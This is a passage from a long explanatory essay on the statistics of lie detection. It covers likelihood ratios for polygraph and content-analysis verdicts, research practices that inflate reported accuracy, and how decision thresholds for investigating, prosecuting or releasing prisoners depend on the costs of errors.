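
The failed test had a ratio of 5 as evidence of lying but only 2.6 as evidence of guilt. Even with a perfect lie detector, the ratio for guilt would be only 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5.

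It is also hard to decide whom to compare the suspect with. A DNA analyst can estimate how common a profile is in a population, but a polygraph examiner needs to know how often truthful people fail, and that depends on their state of mind. Suppose the 16% failure rate among truthful people is an average, with four in five calm and failing 10% of the time, and one in five terrified and failing 40% of the time. If liars fail 80% of the time in either state, the ratio is 8 for a calm person, 2 for a terrified one, and 5 if the examiner knows nothing about the person. Deskovic failed after hours of questioning, so a rate measured on relaxed volunteers would have made his result look much more damning than it was.

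When the defence offers no account, the Forensic Science Regulator allows an expert to use a simple denial of the prosecution's proposition as the alternative, but requires her to disclose that this tends to produce the largest likelihood ratio. "He is telling the truth" is such a denial, and it covers both calm and terrified truth-tellers.

In the same mixture, repeating the test adds less than one might expect. Two failures would have a ratio of 5 × 5, or 25, if the results were independent. But the truthful people who fail once are disproportionately the terrified ones, who are likely to fail again. Here, 4% of truthful people and 64% of liars fail twice, so the ratio is 16. The guidance warns experts against this kind of double counting.

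The concealed information test partly avoids the comparison problem. If it offers five equally plausible details, a person who doesn't know the right one will react most strongly to it about one time in five, whether he is calm or afraid. That chance is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio for a single question can be no higher than 5. The result is evidence only about whether the suspect knows the detail.

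Validation is the remaining difficulty. The Forensic Science Regulator expects validated methods, data fit for the purpose, and regular tests of experts on realistic cases whose answers the organisers know. The rates for human judges and iBorderCtrl come mostly from laboratories. In real interrogations, where the ratio matters most, researchers often cannot find out who lied. Few lie-detection results could meet the conditions for a precise number, and many examiners could offer only their own experience.

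### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to the way experts use the ratio. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, they argue that Bayes' theorem describes how a person should update her own beliefs using her own probabilities, and does not justify multiplying her prior odds by somebody else's ratio. The expert had to decide which alternative explanations to consider and how much weight to give each, and a juror might reasonably decide differently. In the polygraph example, a juror who is sure that the suspect was terrified should use a ratio of 2, even if the examiner correctly reports 5 for people in general.

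Lund and Iyer also want experts to show how much the ratio depends on the assumptions behind it. They propose starting with a narrow set of statistical models and widening it step by step to see what range of ratios the reasonable models give. In the bell-curve example, if liars' scores are spread 20% more widely than truthful people's, the ratio at a score of 2.33 rises only from 6.2 to 6.8, but at a score of 4 it rises from 33 to 109. Hardly anyone scores that high, so a study of a few hundred people could not show which figure is right.

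Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the main objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own ratio and say nobody has ever recommended otherwise. In their account, the expert explains her figure and the assumptions behind it, the lawyers cross-examine her, and the jury accepts, rejects or adapts what she said. They also deny that her ratio could deviate from a true value, because a probability describes what someone knows. Their concern was partly practical, since a party in an Australian case had used the objection 11 days after its publication. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, also criticised the claim that theory does not support experts passing on a ratio.

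The claim that nobody recommends the substitution is too strong. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) quote several texts that come close to recommending it. In one, from 1992, Robertson and Vignaux advise an expert to tell the court that her evidence "multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply. But Lund and Iyer accept that they know of nobody who has explicitly argued that jurors should not use their own ratio.

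A juror can treat an expert's figure as a new piece of evidence and ask how often this expert gives such figures when the person is lying and when he is telling the truth. Suppose an examiner testifies that a suspect's reactions are 100 times more probable if he is lying. If a validation study found that the examiner says this about 40% of liars and 10% of truthful people, her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4.

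The two sides still disagree about experts who have little data. Gittelson and colleagues think that even a purely qualitative opinion should follow the logic of the ratio, because otherwise experts will make bare assertions. Lund and Iyer emphasize openly available data about how well the expert's method performs. Their approach is safer for lie detection, because detectives and examiners rarely learn for certain who lied to them and so have little chance to correct their impressions. In Bond and DePaulo's data, professionals judged no better than other people.

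### The presumption of innocence

Some lawyers object to likelihood ratios altogether. *Algorithms on Trial* (Sallavaci, 2025) examines their arguments about software that analyses DNA mixed from several people. The critics say that a juror who presumes the defendant innocent must start with a zero probability of guilt. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so they argue that the evidence can count only if she abandons the presumption. They add that comparing a prosecution hypothesis with a defence hypothesis replaces proof beyond reasonable doubt with a judgement about which is more likely.

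Sallavaci answers that the presumption of innocence requires jurors to begin without a view and to convict only if the prosecution proves its case. It does not require them to be certain that the defendant is innocent, because then no evidence could justify a conviction. She also points out that the critics commit the prosecutor's fallacy. The expert compares how probable the evidence is under two propositions, and leaves the jury to decide which proposition is true and whether the case as a whole meets the standard of proof.

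This is a convincing defence of the ratio, but it doesn't settle what probability of guilt a juror should start from. Sallavaci writes at one point that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start of a trial, and at another that the defendant is no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime, which might mean one in a million in a large city. A DNA ratio of a billion would make guilt very likely from either starting point. A failed polygraph with a ratio of 5 would raise the probability of guilt to 83% from the first starting point, but only to five in a million from the second.

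Her defence also relies on the distance between the expert's proposition and the verdict. A jury told that someone's DNA is in a mixture must still make further inferences to decide whether he is guilty. An examiner who asks "Did you kill her?" and reports on whether the denial was a lie leaves the jury almost nothing to infer. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts not to resolve ultimate questions of criminal liability and gives dishonesty as an example of an element beyond the remit of science. In a trial for perjury or fraud, the jury may have to decide whether the defendant lied.

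## Which study practices make reported accuracy too high?

The likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict depends on two error rates measured in a study. If the study found that a method correctly classifies 75% of lies and 75% of truths, the ratio is 3, but if the real figure is 63% for both, the ratio is only 1.7. Honest researchers can make an error of that size through ordinary choices about how to analyse data, which findings to publish and which cases to count.

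### Testing a method on the statements used to build it

In a typical study of content analysis, researchers run a linear discriminant analysis on the raters' scores for each statement. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the lies from the truths. Many researchers then report how many of those same statements the weighted sum classifies correctly.

Any small set of statements contains accidental patterns. For example, the liars in one sample may happen to include several talkative people. The analysis cannot distinguish these accidents from real signs of lying, so it uses both. With the 19 criteria of criteria-based content analysis, it can adjust 19 weights and a cut-off, which is a lot of freedom for only 40 statements. The next 40 statements will contain different accidents, so the method will do worse on them.

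Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of the studies that reported accuracy between 2010 and 2017 had measured it this way. In their simulations, an analysis using 19 criteria unrelated to lying could still appear up to 84% accurate in a sample of 40.

They also simulated a more realistic tool with 19 criteria, each weakly related to lying, and tested it on fresh data. Each criterion had an effect size of 0.27, the average for content criteria in a recent meta-analysis. (The effect size, or d, is the difference between the averages of liars and truth-tellers divided by the standard deviation.) In samples of 40 to 240, which are usual in this field, the reported accuracy was too high by an average of 12 percentage points, ranging from 6 to 29. Researchers needed more than 320 participants to avoid a substantial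 error. Verbal methods beat chance by about 20 points on average, so a 12-point correction would remove more than half of their apparent advantage.

Cross-validation largely fixes this. A researcher with 100 statements can divide them into ten groups, fit the method on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every group has been tested. She can also leave out one statement at a time, which in the simulations gave a figure within 5 points of the accuracy on fresh data, even in small samples.

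Cross-validation can change a study's conclusion. Scientific Content Analysis, or SCAN, is a method that the FBI and other US agencies have trained staff to use. Kleinberg and colleagues took SCAN ratings from published studies in which people described a bad experience, real or invented. SCAN was 61.5% accurate without cross-validation, significantly better than chance, but its accuracy fell to 51.3% with cross-validation, no better than guessing.

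Readers can roughly adjust the accuracy reported in an older study without cross-validation. If researchers report 75% accuracy from 80 participants, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest subtracting at least 12 points. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) applies this correction to criteria-based content analysis as a whole, lowering its accuracy from about 70% to 58%. The 58% is only a guess, because the 12 points are an average over simulated samples of different sizes.

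Cross-validation cannot correct for a sample that is unusual as a whole. In 2012 Leanne ten Brinke and her co-author studied televised appeals for missing relatives, some made by people who had murdered them. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language together distinguished truthful from deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy. In *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (2025), ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues tested the same cues on new cases. Some of the cues appeared again, but according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, together they did no better than chance.

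Researchers should report whether they measured accuracy on the statements used to fit the method, on held-out statements or on a new sample, and how many criteria and statements they used. Kleinberg and colleagues also ask researchers to register the cross-validation procedure in advance, because otherwise they could try several and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. Researchers can publish the fitted classifier as a file so that others can test it on their own data.

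### Small studies and selective publication

Reported accuracy is too high when journals publish only the significant results of small studies. Suppose that a cue differs between liars and truth-tellers by d = 0.10. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, someone who uses the cue in the best possible way will be right 52% of the time. Now suppose that many laboratories each test the cue on 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers. In samples this small, a difference must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. Only about one laboratory in twenty will find a difference that large, and some of those differences will be in the wrong direction. If only the significant results are published, the cue will appear at least six times as strong as it is, and a reader will think that it can classify 63% of statements correctly.

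Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to examine research on cues to deception and concluded that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. As Mac Giolla and Ly (2019) put it in *What to do with all these Bayes factors*, the research up to 2003 is compatible with there being no reliable cues. Brennen and Magnussen add that, in Luke's analysis, the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked.

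Sporer and Ulatowska object that such reanalyses rely on outdated data. The main source was a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 cues and found a median d of 0.10. Nearly all of its studies dated from 1970 to 1997, when most researchers were interested in non-verbal behaviour. Only six of the studies reported any criteria from criteria-based content analysis. Newer meta-analyses of verbal cues give larger average effects, such as 0.25 for adults and 0.40 for children.

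The newer figures may also be inflated, although they are a fair objection to the claim that nothing works. Sporer and Ulatowska themselves warn that many of the underlying studies were underpowered or selectively reported. Brennen and Magnussen list two meta-analyses of criteria-based content analysis by largely the same team. The earlier one found an effect size of 1.01, and an extended version that took research bias into account found 0.74. This would lower the best possible accuracy from about 69% to 64%.

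Researchers can also select results within a single study. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (Neequaye, 2025) examines a cue called complications, meaning difficulties that a speaker mentions, such as a missed train. Raters have to decide what counts as a complication, and this flexibility can produce false positives. If a researcher tried five independent ways of coding a worthless cue, she would have a 23% chance of at least one significant result, compared with 5% for a single coding. Different codings of the same statements are not independent, so the real chance would be lower than 23%, but still above 5%.

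The number of speakers matters as much as the number of judges. Many experiments have over a hundred judges but only eight or ten statements. People differ much more in how detectable their lies are than in how well they detect other people's, so a study with four liars may happen to have picked four bad liars, which would raise its reported accuracy. A report should give the numbers of speakers and judges, explain how the researchers chose the sample size, and list every cue they measured, including those that made no difference.

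### Judges who learn the test set

Experimenters sometimes teach judges a rule, for example that false accounts tend to be shorter than true ones, and then show them a series of statements. Brennen and Magnussen point out that after several statements, the judges also know what counts as short in this experiment and can adjust their threshold. A detective with one statement from one suspect can't make that adjustment because there are no other statements to compare it with.

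Brennen and Magnussen give no figure for the size of this effect, but an invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose that half of the accounts are false, and that true accounts average 300 words and false ones 250, both with a standard deviation of 50. A judge who has learned to treat accounts under 275 words as false is right 69% of the time. A detective who thinks anything under 325 words is short, and therefore false, is right 62% of the time and disbelieves 69% of the true accounts. If she uses a cutoff of 375 words, she is right 53% of the time and disbelieves almost everybody.

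No expert can give the correct threshold for how much detail separates a truthful account from a lie. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* explains that the amount of detail depends on the speaker's personality, the questions, how attentive the speaker was during the event and how long ago it took place. A threshold from one experiment may therefore be far off in a different interview.

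Brennen and Magnussen recommend that researchers train judges and then collect one decision from each. For existing studies, they suggest reanalysing only each judge's first decision after training. Both approaches need many judges. With one decision per judge, measuring accuracy to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 of them. Some researchers have used the design with fewer. In one experiment in Sporer and Ulatowska's review, 216 participants each watched one of 72 recordings. If judges saw several statements, the report should include the number of statements, whether the judges received feedback, and their accuracy on the first statement.

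### Leaving out unclear results

Polygraph examiners and some other testers can call a result inconclusive. If researchers leave these results out, the accuracy they report applies only to the easier cases.

| Result | Liars | Truthful people | Likelihood ratio for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Unclear | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Pass | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |

The examiner tested 200 people, reached a verdict on 150 of them, and was right about 130. He can report an accuracy of 87% by leaving out the 50 people without a verdict, but he correctly classified only 65% of everyone he tested. Both figures are correct, and a person about to take the test needs to know both.

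An examiner can raise the accuracy of his verdicts by withholding them when scores are close to the threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, where liars' scores averaged one standard deviation above those of truthful people, a threshold midway between the averages gives an accuracy of 69%. If the examiner calls every score within one standard deviation of that threshold unclear, his accuracy rises to 82%. The test is no better than before, and he now gives a verdict on only 38% of people.

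An unclear result is also evidence. Truthful people in the table are more likely than liars to get one, so if a detective starts with a 50% estimate that the suspect is lying, an unclear result should lower it to 40%. She might easily treat the result as suspicious instead. If an agency counts unclear results as failures, 40% of truthful people fail, and the likelihood ratio of a failure drops from 7 to 2.25.

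Leaving out the unclear cases can also make a figure too low. The ratio for a failed test would be 6.1 instead of the correct 7, because the omission removes more truthful people than liars. The simplest solution is to publish all six counts. Researchers should also report who decided that a result was unclear, by what rule, and whether that person knew anything else about the case.

### Confessions as ground truth

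Researchers who study how a test performs on real suspects often use confessions to establish who lied. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* warns, citing the psychologist William Iacono, that a confession may depend on the outcome of the test. Examiners usually press a suspect to confess if they think he failed, but not if they think he passed.

Counting only the cases confirmed by a confession can make a worthless test look perfect. Suppose there are 200 burglaries with two suspects each, one guilty and one innocent. The examiner's test is no better than tossing a coin. He tests the suspects in random order, stops as soon as one fails, and interrogates everyone who fails. Of the guilty people he interrogates, 40% confess, and innocent people never do.

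The examiner will carry out about 300 tests and get half of them wrong, passing 75 guilty suspects and failing 75 innocent ones. Thirty guilty suspects will fail and confess. In ten of those cases, the innocent suspect had already passed, so the confession also confirms the innocent suspect's result. A researcher who counts only results confirmed by a confession will have 40 of them, all correct, and will report an accuracy of 100%. Her study will include none of the 150 errors, because the guilty suspects who passed were not interrogated and the innocent suspects who failed had nothing to confess.

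False confessions make the problem worse, because the researcher counts each one as confirmation that the test detected a lie. Jeffrey Deskovic failed a lie-detector test and falsely confessed to murder. Until DNA identified the real killer, a study of this kind would have counted his test result as correct.

The burglary example is extreme, and no one can tell how much the problem inflates actual field results without knowing about the cases researchers could not confirm. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) contrasts the National Research Council's conclusion that the test's error rate is unknown with polygraph proponents' claims that the test is at least 90% accurate. Brennen and Magnussen report that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar found the evidence weak and thought proponents consistently interpreted it too favourably.

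Researchers reporting a field study should state how many people took the test, how many cases they could confirm, and what happened to the rest. They should also state whether the evidence confirming each case was independent of the test. DNA analysed by a laboratory that did not know the polygraph result would be independent. A confession made before anyone scored the test would be better evidence than one made afterwards.

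### From a group difference to one person

Even a study that avoids all these problems may be little help in judging whether a particular person is lying. Researchers often report a statistically significant difference between liars and truth-tellers on some measure. Significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a difference can be significant in a large study and still be far too small to help a detective.

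Brennen and Magnussen describe psychologist Liam Satchell's proposal to also report the overlap coefficient, the share of the liars' and truth-tellers' score distributions that overlaps. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the best possible accuracy is 1 minus half the overlap. The table applies this formula to effect sizes from the literature, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Overlap | Best possible accuracy |
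|---|---|---|---|
| Median cue in the 2003 meta-analysis | 0.10 | 96% | 52% |
| Average single criterion in content analysis | 0.27 | 89% | 55% |
| Number of verifiable details in an account | 0.49 | 81% | 60% |
| Content analysis, extended meta-analysis | 0.74 | 71% | 64% |
| Content analysis, earlier meta-analysis | 1.01 | 61% | 69% |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, and Brennen and Magnussen accept that some of these effects would count as large elsewhere. But even in the last row, three in ten classifications would be wrong.

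A group's average accuracy is also a poor guide to any one judge's accuracy. Sporer and Ulatowska note that someone who assesses eight statements must get at least seven right to do significantly better than chance. With a hundred judges, an average of 55% can be significantly better than chance even if hardly any of the judges meet that standard individually.

### What a Bayes factor measures

Some deception researchers now report Bayes factors, which look much like the likelihood ratios that forensic scientists use. A Bayes factor of 8 means that a study's data are eight times as probable if an effect exists as if it does not. A reader could easily take it to mean that a suspect's behaviour is eight times as probable if he is lying as if he is telling the truth.

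Mac Giolla and Ly use a study by Warmelink and colleagues, about the order of unexpected questions in an interview, to explain how to interpret Bayes factors. Of the study's 22 Bayes factors, 19 were between 1/3 and 3, which researchers conventionally regard as weak evidence either way. One of the other three was 3.58, which would raise the probability that the effect is real from 50% to 78%. Mac Giolla and Ly think Luke's findings justify more scepticism, so they also try a starting probability of 8%, purely as an illustration. The same Bayes factor then raises the probability to only 24%, and a factor of 11.5 would be needed to reach 50%.

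In their *Reply to Mac Giolla and Ly (2019)*, Warmelink and her co-authors broadly agree, but they argue that no single prior probability suits the whole field because some hypotheses are more plausible than others. If researchers publish the Bayes factor, readers can apply their own prior probability. They also accept that a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Another of their Bayes factors was 3.64, but it stayed above their cut-off of 3 only if they expected a difference of between about 4 and 16 details. Since a larger difference was plausible, they conclude that the result was not robust. They estimate that a replication would need 130 participants to find moderate evidence for the effect if it is real, and 328 to find moderate evidence against it if it is not.

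Evidence that an effect exists in general can be stronger than the evidence a single verdict provides about one person, as an experiment by Verschuere and colleagues shows. Judges who applied an explicit decision rule to a single cue, how detailed a statement was, were right 66.4% of the time, while judges who used several cues were right 59.1% of the time. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, give the Bayes factor for this difference as 7.95. If the single-cue judges were equally accurate on lies and truths, a "lie" verdict from one of them had a likelihood ratio of only about 2, which would raise a detective's estimate of the chance of a lie from 50% to 66%.

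Zickfeld and Elbæk repeated the work with 549 participants and confirmed this advantage. They did not confirm the related finding that judges also do better with the single cue when they have no explicit rule. A replication can strengthen the evidence that a method helps judges on average, but it doesn't make any one verdict more reliable.

A larger study can give stronger evidence that liars and truth-tellers differ on a cue, but it doesn't make the cue better evidence about any one person. Suppose a researcher compares 500 liars with 500 truth-tellers and finds an effect size of exactly 0.27. The data are about 9,000 times more probable if the true effect is 0.27 than if it is zero. (Researchers who allow for a range of possible effects would get a smaller figure.) For a suspect who scores the same as the average liar, the likelihood ratio is only 1.04, and for one who scores a full standard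 deviation higher, it is 1.4. A prosecutor who told a jury that the evidence for lying was 9,000 to 1 would be giving them the figure for the difference between the groups, which is almost no help in judging whether the defendant lied.

### Reporting guidelines

Sporer and Ulatowska ask researchers to publish effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals for every behaviour they observed, whether or not the difference was significant. If judges say how confident they are, the report should give the number of judgements at each level of confidence as well as the accuracy. Otherwise a reader might not notice that the high accuracy of the most confident judgements comes from only a few cases. They also warn against comparing the accuracy of a statistical classifier, especially one that was not cross-validated, with that of human judges, who had no chance to fit their judgements to the correct answers.

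Researchers have published 12 principles for designing, analysing and reporting studies of verbal cues. In their accompanying analyses of two sets of accounts, one of 29 and one of 200, adding variables to the classification raised its apparent accuracy, even when those variables were random numbers. The researchers also advise against reducing each criterion to "above the median" or "below the median", because this discards information about how often the criterion occurred.

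Kleinberg and colleagues recommend larger samples and suggest that laboratories collect data together. For rare material, such as allegations of child abuse whose truth researchers can establish, joint collection may be the only way to get enough statements. Guidelines let readers see how researchers dealt with the difficulty of finding out who lied, but they cannot remove that difficulty.

### Comparing people with themselves

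Some people say a lot and others say little, whether or not they are lying. *Detecting Lies via a Theme-Selection Strategy* describes growing interest in within-person comparisons, which can reduce the effect of this difference. For instance, an interviewer can calculate the proportion of someone's details that are verifiable instead of counting the verifiable ones. She can also compare a disputed statement with a baseline of statements by the same person that she knows to be true.

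The benefit of comparing a suspect's statement with his own earlier true statements depends on how many of them the interviewer has. Suppose that lying shortens an account by 25 words, that people's usual accounts differ with a standard deviation of 40 words, and that each person's accounts vary from occasion to occasion with a standard deviation of 30 words. If the interviewer compares the suspect with other people, she can be right at most 60% of the time. Comparing his statement with one earlier true statement raises this maximum only to 62%, because the earlier statement varies too. With ten true statements, she could reach 65%.

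The baseline also has to come from similar circumstances. A suspect may speak freely about his journey to the police station and guardedly about the murder simply because the murder is frightening to discuss. The comparison question test also compares one person's responses with each other, and frightened truthful people can still fail it.

*A Personal Model of Trumpery* goes further and fits a model to a single person. The researchers compared the language of factually correct and incorrect tweets from Donald Trump's first presidency, then tested the model on tweets not used to build it. Fact-checkers had labeled the tweets, and they could establish whether a tweet was wrong but not whether Trump believed it. The model outperformed general models from earlier research, though Brennen and Magnussen put its hit rate at only 74%. Few investigators could build such a model of a suspect, because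 they would rarely have so many fact-checked statements by one person.

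## Which figures does each decision need: to investigate, to prosecute, to release?

A detective who thinks there is a 40% chance that a suspect lied about his alibi should probably check it. A prosecutor who thinks the same should not charge him on that basis. They can agree about the evidence and still be right to act differently, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a wrongful charge.

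### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a statement is a lie, given the test result and all the other evidence. Someone who treats the statement as a lie makes a mistake if it is true. Call the cost of that mistake C_FP, for a false positive. Someone who treats it as true makes a mistake if it is a lie, at a cost of C_FN, for a false negative. The expected costs are:

acting as if it is a lie: (1 − p) × C_FP

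acting as if it is true: p × C_FN

The first is smaller than the second when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a needless alibi check costs a detective one hour, and a missed lie costs her nine hours on the wrong trail, she should check whenever the probability of a lie is above 1/10. If a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the same rule tells her to convict only above 19/20, or 95%. (Correct decisions can have costs too. C_FP and C_FN then stand for how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one.)

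The rule also works in reverse: the probability at which people act implies how bad they consider each kind of mistake. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an agency that suspends people once their chance of having lied reaches 5% is in effect treating a missed liar as 19 times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

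In odds form, the rule is to act when the likelihood ratio times the prior odds exceeds C_FP / C_FN. A juror who needs a 95% probability of guilt to convict and starts from even odds therefore needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19.

### One method at two thresholds

The error rates of criteria-based content analysis depend heavily on the threshold. Brennen and Magnussen report that a threshold loose enough to catch 95% of lies also flags 75% of true statements as lies, while one strict enough to flag only 1% of true statements catches just under 9% of lies. The table shows how likely a statement is to be a lie after each verdict, if lies and true statements were equally likely beforehand.

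| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Probability of a lie after a "lie" verdict | 56% | 90% |
| Probability of a lie after a "truth" verdict | 17% | 48% |

At the looser threshold, a "lie" verdict is nearly useless, but a "truth" verdict is informative. At the stricter threshold, the reverse is true.

These rates were calculated with a formula, not measured at real cut-offs. The formula comes from *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that converted one pooled effect size into pairs of error rates by assuming that scores for true and fabricated statements form bell curves of equal width. There, a "hit" was a true statement that the method recognised as true. Brennen and Magnussen use the figures for catching lies,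 which makes no difference if the two curves are equally wide. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2019) later found that they had entered one study twice and lowered the effect size from 1.03 to 0.98. This correction raises the first rate from 73% to 75% and lowers the second from 9.7% to just under 9%.

An expert could not simply choose the stricter threshold, either, because content analysis has no established cut-off score, according to the 2016 meta-analysis. The two thresholds are therefore best read as illustrating what such a method could offer if it had established cut-offs.

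### Investigating

A detective needs to know how many false leads she will check for each true one, and how much work each check takes. Suppose she has 1,000 statements and 100 of them are lies. If she checks them all, she will make ten checks for each lie.

At the looser threshold, content analysis flags 770 statements, 95 of them lies, so she needs about eight checks per lie. The stricter threshold flags 18 statements, nine of them lies, so she needs two checks per lie but leaves the other 91 lies unchecked. If she has time for only 18 checks, the stricter threshold is better, since 18 statements picked at random would contain about two lies.

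If she has more time, what she should check depends on the hours lost to needless checks and missed lies. At the looser threshold, 12% of the flagged statements are lies, compared with 2% of those that pass. With one hour lost to a needless check and nine to a missed lie, she should check the flagged statements and skip the rest. The looser threshold can therefore help her even though its "lie" verdict is almost worthless, because its "truth" verdict saves her 230 checks. But someone has to score all 1,000 statements first, which could easily take longer than those checks.

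An investigation can also harm the person under suspicion, though a phone call to confirm his alibi does him little harm. The National Research Council warned that in security screening, agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or pay for expensive investigations to find the few real threats among those who failed the test.

Brennen and Magnussen ask how the police could use a method that was right 80% of the time, which is better than the most promising methods achieve. They think it might help to pick out a main suspect from a larger group, though they expect such cases to be rare. If ten suspects all denied a crime that one of them committed, the method would flag an average of 1.8 innocent people and miss the culprit in one case out of five. Investigators could reasonably use the results to decide whom to look at first, but the results would be a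 bad reason to stop looking at anyone. Brennen and Magnussen fear that investigators would stop, and that using weak methods too eagerly would produce tunnel vision and miscarriages of justice.

### Prosecuting

A prosecutor needs the likelihood ratio and a measure of its uncertainty, which is very large for content analysis. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment*, tried to correct for selective publication across 71 studies and concluded that the results varied too much for a precise estimate. Brennen and Magnussen give a pooled effect size of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.06. If the threshold flags 1% of true statements, that gives a "lie" verdict a likelihood ratio of 5.6, with a range from 2.8 to 10.

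That range matters in court. Suppose a jury must be 95% sure to convict someone of perjury, where the lie itself is the crime. If the ratio is 10, the lie-detection result is enough for a jury that is already 65% sure from the other evidence, but if the ratio is 2.8, the jury must already be 87% sure. The range covers only the uncertainty about the average study, and a particular case may differ from the average.

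The prosecutor also needs to know whether the result is independent of her other evidence. Center for Inquiry (2005) describes a demonstration in which several polygraph examiners tested the same group of employees. Each examiner was told that a different employee might be the culprit. All of them found the employee named to them deceptive, cleared the others and expressed complete confidence. A prosecutor with both the tip and the polygraph result would have thought she had two pieces of evidence, although the result only repeated the tip.

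Two pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but the ratio for the second has to take the first into account. Suppose a detective's tip has a ratio of 3, and a failed test has a ratio of 5 when the examiner knows nothing about the case. Multiplying them gives 15, which raises a 50% probability of guilt to 94%. But suppose an examiner who has heard the tip fails 90% of guilty people whom the detective suspects and 60% of innocent ones. A failed test from him has a ratio of only 1.5, so the combined ratio is 4.5 and the probability is 82%. An examiner's report should therefore state what he knew about the case before the test, and whether the study that supplied his error rates used examiners who knew as much.

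Content analysis raises a different problem of independence, because the expert and the judge assess the same account. Amado, Arce and Fariña (2015) report that Spanish courts convicted in 93.3% of cases when an expert's report based on content analysis supported the testimony, and acquitted in every case when it did not. The judges may have followed the experts, or a detailed, coherent account may have convinced both separately. A judge who believes a witness because her account is detailed, and becomes surer because an expert has scored that detail, is counting it twice.

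In cases like these, the expert usually assesses the accuser's statement and not the suspect's denial, so a false positive now means disbelieving a real victim, and a missed lie can put an innocent person in prison. The prosecution relies on the "truth" verdict. At the looser threshold, a true statement is five times as likely as a lie to receive that verdict (25% against 5%). At the stricter threshold, it is only 1.1 times as likely. A court worried about convicting innocent people should therefore prefer the looser threshold, although three out of four truthful victims would fail the test. The 2016 meta-analysis describes a compromise that sets the two error rates equal, so that the method wrongly rejects 30% of true accusations and accepts 30% of false ones.

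### Releasing a prisoner

A parole authority needs to know how likely it is that someone who passed was lying. With TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, that probability is

(1 − TPR) × b / [(1 − TPR) × b + (1 − FPR) × (1 − b)]

Suppose 1,000 prisoners tell the authority they have stopped contacting their victims, and 200 of them are lying. The authority releases those who pass a content analysis of their statements and keeps the others in prison.

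| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Liars released | 10 | 182 |
| Truthful prisoners released | 200 | 792 |
| Truthful prisoners kept | 600 | 8 |
| Chance that a released prisoner lied | 5% | 19% |

The stricter threshold barely helps here, because it lowers the chance that a released prisoner lied only from 20% to 19%. The looser threshold lowers it to 5%, but the authority then keeps three quarters of the truthful prisoners in prison. The authority needs both figures, because it could avoid releasing any liars by releasing no one. It also needs to know how much more dangerous the liars are than the truthful prisoners, because a prisoner may lie about a phone call and never hurt anybody again.

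### Net benefit

The table does not show which threshold the authority should choose. That depends on how bad it thinks releasing a liar is compared with keeping a truthful prisoner. Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and many medical researchers now report a figure called net benefit. It counts the cases that a test catches and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their cost:

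net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people tested, and t is the probability above which the decision-maker would act. By the cost rule, t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cases. A decision curve plots the net benefit for every plausible value of t. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, say that readers should also compare the test with treating everybody and treating nobody, since a doctor can do either without a test.

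For the prisoners, "treating" means keeping someone in prison. Releasing everybody has a net benefit of zero, and the table gives the net benefit of each alternative per 1,000 prisoners. The last column assumes that the authority could move the cut-off to suit how seriously it takes each kind of error.

| Authority keeps a prisoner if the chance of a lie exceeds | Releasing a liar is this many times as bad as keeping a truthful prisoner | Keep everybody | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Best cut-off |
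|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 158 | 158 | 17 | 160 |
| 10% | 9 | 111 | 123 | 17 | 125 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 40 | 16 | 75 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −143 | −67 | 14 | 44 |
| 50% | 1 | −600 | −410 | 10 | 13 |

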